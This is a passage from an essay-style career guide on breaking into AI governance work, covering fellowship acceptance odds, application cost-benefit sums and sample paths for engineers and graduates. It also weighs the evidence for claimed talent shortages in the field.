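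Applicants' chances also differ greatly. A reader of Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* argued that a few applicants probably have a very good chance and most have almost none. Suppose one applicant in five has a 16% chance at each programme and the other four have 1%, so the average chance is still 4%. After six applications, a strong applicant has a 65% chance of at least one offer, and each of the others has about a 6% chance.

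Few people know which group they are in, but their application results help them find out. In this example, someone rejected by all six programmes has about a 9% chance of being a strong applicant, down from 20%, and about a 2.3% chance of getting into a seventh. Reaching a final interview would be evidence that an applicant is strong. Someone who never gets past the first stage should probably improve their work before sending more applications.

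The blogger yeedrag recorded applying to seven programmes in 2025. The applications took about 60 hours, including 22 for MATS and 3.5 for ERA. Three programmes made offers, including ERA, which yeedrag believed accepted only about 1% of applicants. MATS made no offer, despite yeedrag's perfect coding score. People with good results are more likely to write about them, but three offers at such low acceptance rates would still be very surprising if every applicant had the same chance. Yeedrag already had a first-author research paper and experience of attacking AI models to find weaknesses.

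Pivotal suggests that applicants calculate whether an application is worth the time. They add the stipend and expenses to the value of the fellowship's other benefits, subtract what they would otherwise earn, and multiply the result by their chance of success. They then subtract the value of the hours spent applying and add a little for what they learn.

In one of Pivotal's examples, a professional would earn £16,000 in the same period, values the fellowship's other benefits at £10,000 and has a 10% chance. The application takes three hours at £60 an hour, and Pivotal counts £1,500 for expenses and £10 for what the applicant learns. With the senior stipend of £8,000, the result is:

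0.10 × (£9,500 + £10,000 − £16,000) − £180 + £10 = £180

With the ordinary stipend, the result is −£20. The result depends mostly on the £10,000 figure, which is a guess, so the calculation is more useful for identifying one's assumptions than for making the decision.

### Getting in without a fellowship

Experienced engineers can often apply directly for jobs. GovAI's research posts don't require a particular degree, and METR relies mainly on its own work tests. A fellowship is most useful to someone who has no relevant work to show or doesn't yet know which questions matter.

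An engineer can also create that evidence by publishing an analysis. When an agency proposes a new chip limit, for instance, the engineer could work out which existing products fall on each side of it and how a manufacturer might redesign one to pass. The analysis should answer a question that officials or researchers already have, and the engineer should send it to a few of them before publishing. A short piece that corrects a real mistake is likely to be more persuasive than a long general essay on AI governance.

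Secondments let an engineer try the work while keeping a permanent job. The employer has to agree, and a chip company's employee could hardly work on export licences that affect that company. Contract work has fewer obstacles. Epoch AI has used contractors to analyse data centres, and the European AI Office pays outside firms for evaluations. But AI models can already do some of the simpler tasks, so the supply of contract work may not be steady.

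Two new schemes are aimed at people who would be reluctant to accept a student-sized stipend. The MATS Residency pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year and lasts 6 to 24 months, according to MATS. It takes up to 30 people a year. They all need a substantial body of research, but it can be confidential or unpublished, which helps people from industry. Coefficient Giving's AI security incubator covers compute verification and offers support for salaries and research, according to Opportunities for Youth's *Top Artificial Intelligence Safety, Governance, Security, and Policy Fellowships Open for Applications* (2026).

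### A possible sequence for a mid-career hardware engineer

An American who has designed chips for 12 years and earns $200,000 could take BlueDot's six-week course in the evenings in early 2027, then spend a few weekends on an analysis of a chip rule or a location check. Before publishing anything, they should check their employment contract's terms on outside work and confidential information. Talking to two or three researchers would show whether anyone needs the analysis.

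If the response is good, they can start applying in the spring. The MATS Residency next opens in March, but it would suit this engineer only if much of their work had been research. They could also apply directly to think tanks, BIS or a company that builds verification tools, and to Horizon if its next round opens in the summer.

A research fellowship is expensive at this stage. A senior fellow at IAPS in Washington would receive $27,000 for three months, while the engineer would earn $50,000 in their current job. Giving up $23,000 may be worthwhile for a mentor and a network in Washington, but not if a think tank would hire the engineer anyway. IAPS lets a few exceptional candidates do the fellowship part-time.

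European engineers with at least eight years' experience can also apply to a programme for senior people that Talos started in 2026. It offers 12-month placements in Brussels that pay €5,000 a month. Some participants take only the training, which they can combine with a full-time job.

### A possible sequence for a new computer science graduate

Fellowships make more sense for graduates, who have less salary to lose. Graduates need to start on applications soon, because the early-2027 programmes have closed and summer deadlines come early. For summer 2026, applications closed on 18 January for MATS, 2 February for IAPS, 1 March for GovAI's Washington programme and 3 May for Pivotal. If the 2027 dates are similar, a graduate who starts in December has about six weeks before the first deadline.

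BlueDot's six-day version would fit into the holidays. The graduate could then do a small project, such as estimating a new model's training compute in two ways, and use it in every application. yeedrag recommends spending some time on the general MATS form because most fellowships ask similar questions, so applicants can reuse their answers. Applying to five or six programmes in this way might take 50 hours.

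The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is a good option for someone who gets no offers. It is online and unpaid and, according to yeedrag, accepted about 18% of applicants to its autumn 2025 round. A SPAR mentor who works in AI safety could later write the kind of reference that helped applicants at MATS.

The graduate should apply for ordinary engineering jobs alongside fellowships. A year or two at a chip maker, cloud provider or security company would pay much better than a series of fellowships and teach skills that few policy researchers have. The graduate could then reapply for fellowships with a stronger record or apply directly for a governance job.

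## Which expertise is scarce, and how good the evidence is

80,000 Hours tells people with technical backgrounds that AI governance has far more open roles than qualified people. Yet most fellowships reject at least nine in ten applicants. Both can be true if employers want people with much more experience than the typical fellowship applicant. But 80,000 Hours doesn't count the vacancies or the qualified people, so its claim depends on the judgement of the experts it consulted.

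Better figures are hard to find. In April 2026 a newcomer to the field collected everything they could about hiring in AI safety from roughly the previous three years, and found almost no current public information about what governance organisations need. The most comprehensive source was a set of 2023 interviews with a small number of people who were hiring.

### Many juniors, few supervisors

The same reviewer found 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy work, and guessed that several hundred fellows complete them each year. The September 2025 head count found roughly 500 governance staff. If that number keeps growing by 30% a year, it would create about 150 new posts a year, or 300 if the count missed half of the staff. Some fellows find work in government offices or companies that the count leaves out, and other posts open when people leave. Even so, new fellows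 probably outnumber the junior openings.

The imbalance looks worse in technical safety research. The reviewer expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026, while 21% growth from a staff of 600 would add only about 130 jobs.

Many of the openings are for experienced people. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. It classed a role as accessible to people early in their careers if the title included a word such as "fellow" or "junior", or if the advert asked for no more than two years' experience. Only 6% of the roles qualified, while 46% had explicitly senior titles, such as director or chief of staff. Only 11 adverts gave a minimum number of years' experience, and the median minimum was four.

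A single-day count of vacancies exaggerates the difference between senior and junior hiring if senior posts take longer to fill. Suppose an employer advertises 12 junior and 12 senior posts a year, and fills each junior post in one month and each senior post in six. On an average day it has one junior vacancy and six senior ones, although it hires equal numbers of each. The June count is good evidence that a junior applicant will find few openings on any given day, but not that organisations hire few juniors over a year.

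MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, only a few of them about governance. Technical organisations lacked senior people to supervise juniors, even when they had money to hire, so they looked for people who could work alone from the start. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports the same preference among employers in research, policy and communications.

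Supervision also limits fellowships. MATS has about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows in each cohort, so doubling its intake would require many more mentors or leave each fellow with much less attention. But the 2026 reviewer found that at least a few governance programmes left places empty despite having plenty of applicants. A lack of mentors can't explain this, so the organisers must have thought the remaining applicants too weak or been unable to tell which of them were good enough.

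### Noisy selection, low pay and hiring rules

Applications are a poor guide to how well fellows later do, and MATS calls fine distinctions among the strongest applicants largely guesswork. This uncertainty mainly affects who gets a place, not how many places there are. It can still leave a job empty if the employer fears a bad hire more than a vacancy, which is more likely when nobody has time to supervise a new hire.

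Employers in the MATS interviews most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a colleague they knew. This puts experienced outsiders at a disadvantage. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, policy and law. They called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. Some senior people are evidently trying to enter the field, but their accounts don't show how many would have done the jobs well.

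Low pay can keep posts open too. Many of the organisations BlueDot spoke to have fewer than 50 staff and can't match the salaries of large technology companies. An institute that can't find a security engineer for $150,000 might find several for $300,000.

AISI and the European AI Office show how much an employer's own rules affect hiring. By August 2025 AISI had around 250 staff, about twice as many as the AI Office, according to Transformer. AISI started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million, and didn't have the AI Office's citizenship rule or rigid pay scales. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that the pool of European AI specialists was very small in any case. But AISI's growth suggests that the AI Office would have found hiring much easier if it had had AISI's money and rules.

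Some employers could use more people but can't hire them. A few large organisations in the MATS interviews had internal headcount limits, and CAISI has a small budget and may face a legal cap on experts.

Employers rarely publish how long governance posts stay open, but 80,000 Hours' job board allows a rough estimate. The board carried 3,654 adverts in AI safety and security in the three years to March 2026, or about 100 a month (*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*). It had more than 300 open roles in September 2025 (80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025)), so an average advert stayed up for about three months. The monthly number varied, with a record in January 2025 (80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025)), and an advert can disappear because its deadline has passed, even if the post is unfilled. Still, three months does not suggest that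 employers are generally unable to fill posts.

### What the wider labour market shows

The best-known sceptical evidence is a 2021 report by Diana Gehlhaus and Ilya Rahkovsky of CSET, a think tank at Georgetown. They looked at how employment and wages grew in AI-related occupations between 2015 and 2019. Employers who can't find enough people usually have to raise pay, so unusually fast wage growth is a sign of a shortage.

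CSET found strong signs of a shortage only among computer and information research scientists. Training seemed to be keeping up with demand for software developers and data scientists, and there was no notable shortage of project managers. Tech Brew's *AI Hiring Is Hard, but That Doesn’t Mean There’s a Skills Gap* (2021) summarised this as little evidence of a massive, urgent skills gap. In its own summary, CSET was more cautious and said only that some groups are more likely than others to be in short supply.

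This finding may not apply to AI governance. The data end three years before ChatGPT, and CSET's definition of the AI workforce covered about 9% of all American workers. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) used a narrower definition that included only people who build, train or deploy AI systems. They trained a classifier to recognise job adverts for this work, then multiplied each occupation's share of such adverts by the number of people employed in it. They estimated that the United States had about 519,000 AI developers in March 2026, compared with nearly 28 million AI workers under the old definition.

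Even the smaller figure is about a thousand times the 500 governance staff in the AI safety head count, so governance employers could have a severe shortage of chip security specialists without any visible effect on national wages.

The difference in size also makes a shortage of people who understand how AI models work unlikely. If one American AI developer in a thousand moved into governance, those 500 staff would double. Governance employers have trouble finding people who also know how policy is made, can work with little supervision and will accept the salary. 80,000 Hours says even a computer science bachelor's degree is often highly valued in Washington, which makes sense if a skill common in industry is rare in a senator's office.

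### Shared funders and shared sources

Several organisations that describe a shortage depend on the same funder as the employers. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, supports MATS, and has given large sums to GovAI and Epoch AI. All of them benefit when more skilled people apply. Training organisations also have an interest in reporting a shortage, because it is a reason to fund training. BlueDot ends its article on hiring needs by recommending its own course.

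The sources also rely on each other. The 2026 reviewer warned that much of the review's evidence came from MATS and from grant-makers at Coefficient Giving. The reviewer also wrote the analysis of job adverts, using data from 80,000 Hours. Several apparently separate reports may therefore repeat the views of a fairly small group of people.

But shared funding doesn't determine what an organisation finds. Coefficient Giving's money also launched CSET, which still published the sceptical report. The European AI Office's difficulties are also evidence from outside this group. The shortage claims are probably honest, but they mostly record what employers say they want, and employers have little reason to say they have enough good applicants.

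### Ranking the claimed gaps

The ranking below is by strength of evidence. A skill near the bottom may be extremely rare, but nobody has measured the gap well.

| Claimed gap | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Combined technical and policy experience | Interviews in 2023 and 2025; 80,000 Hours' survey of 38 leaders | Better for policy experience than for the combination |
| 2. Research managers | Interviews by MATS and BlueDot; many senior vacancies | Mostly about technical safety research |
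| 3. Information security | Almost half of AI companies' adverts on 80,000 Hours' board | Shows demand, not a lack of applicants |
| 4. Scoping vague technical questions | Conversations with two experts in 2023 | Very few people, and out of date |
| 5. Hardware security | Experts' advice and a few job adverts | No survey or count of vacancies |

**Combined technical and policy experience.** In the 2023 interviews, research institutes, think tanks and AI companies all wanted people who could develop concrete policies. This requires judging whether a policy would do good overall and working out what a particular agency or company would have to do to carry it out. MATS's interviewees in 2025 said many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. They thought people learn much of this only by working in government.

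The leaders in 80,000 Hours' survey also struggled to hire people with policy experience, potential chiefs of staff, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. They listed no technical speciality, which fits poorly with 80,000 Hours' claim that technical skills are the scarce ones. The survey suggests that one to three years of policy experience is plenty, so an engineer could fill much of this gap with a placement in government.

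Job adverts don't conclusively show which expertise is scarce. Research and policy were the most common pair of skills on 80,000 Hours' job board, appearing together in 11.3% of adverts, but "research" can mean legal research as well as technical work. AISI asked for software engineering in a third of its adverts on the board, while other public bodies did so in about 12% of theirs.

**Research managers.** The AI governance team at Rethink Priorities, the parent organisation of IAPS, said in 2023 that the lack of a research manager had limited its growth until it hired one. MATS planned to double its team and fill more than 40 roles a year, according to MATS's *Recruiting Lead* (2026), so some of the demand comes from the growth of training programmes.

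People disagree about where to find these managers. The 2026 reviewer thinks a good research manager doesn't need to be a great researcher. In reply to a similar argument, someone who has hired for technical teams said they could teach a technical person to manage, but couldn't give a manager enough technical understanding to set priorities. MATS seems willing to consider both technical people and managers. Its advert *Research Manager* (2026), for posts in Berkeley, London and Washington, asks for two to five years' experience in any of several areas, including project management, technical research and governance.

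**Information security** appeared in 314 of the 645 adverts from six AI companies (48.7%) and in about 12% of all other adverts. Demand is clearly concentrated in companies, but the true share of security work at these six is probably much lower than 48.7%. 80,000 Hours lists jobs that it thinks could reduce risks from AI, so it includes a company's security posts and leaves out many of its other engineering posts. Adverts also don't show how many qualified people apply. Two other facts are better evidence of scarcity: employers named security experts as especially needed in a 2023 survey, and few programmes train people for this work.

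One scarce skill is scoping vague technical questions, such as "how good will decentralised AI training get?", an example from 2023. An engineer can't start calculating until they have decided what "good" means. A regulator might need to know whether a developer could train a model above 10^25 FLOP across ten sites, with ordinary internet links, for less than twice the usual cost. Contractors can answer that question, but somebody has to know enough about both networks and regulation to ask it. MATS's interviewees described a similar ability, choosing promising problems and setting their limits, as perhaps the hardest skill to develop in technical researchers.

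**Hardware security.** 80,000 Hours recommends specialising in hardware and expects many new regulatory jobs in the field over the next few years. The European AI Office has advertised for people who understand AI chips, and the Chip Security Act would create more work. However, MATS's compute infrastructure track had the lowest offer rate of any of its tracks, so places are hard to get. Few organisations employ hardware security specialists in governance, so two or three new employers could turn a small surplus into a shortage.

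### How AI tools may be changing demand

MATS's interviewees said that experienced engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors do. An experienced engineer notices when a model has designed a program badly and tells it what to fix. Juniors more often accept the result, and somebody has to rewrite it later. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and more people who can choose good questions and check what AI systems produce. Epoch AI's tests, in which models could draw charts but struggled to pick out key findings, are consistent with this expectation.

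So far this is mostly a forecast. Employers advertise mainly senior posts, but a lack of supervisors could also explain that, and there is no comparable count from before AI tools became good. MATS made similar forecasts in 2024 and hasn't formally checked how they turned out. AI tools could even help juniors by answering the basic questions that now take up a supervisor's time.

Governance may change more slowly than technical research because much of the work is explaining things to officials and earning their trust. MATS's interviewees expected these skills to become more valuable. The employers BlueDot spoke to would accept a few impressive projects from junior applicants in place of long experience.
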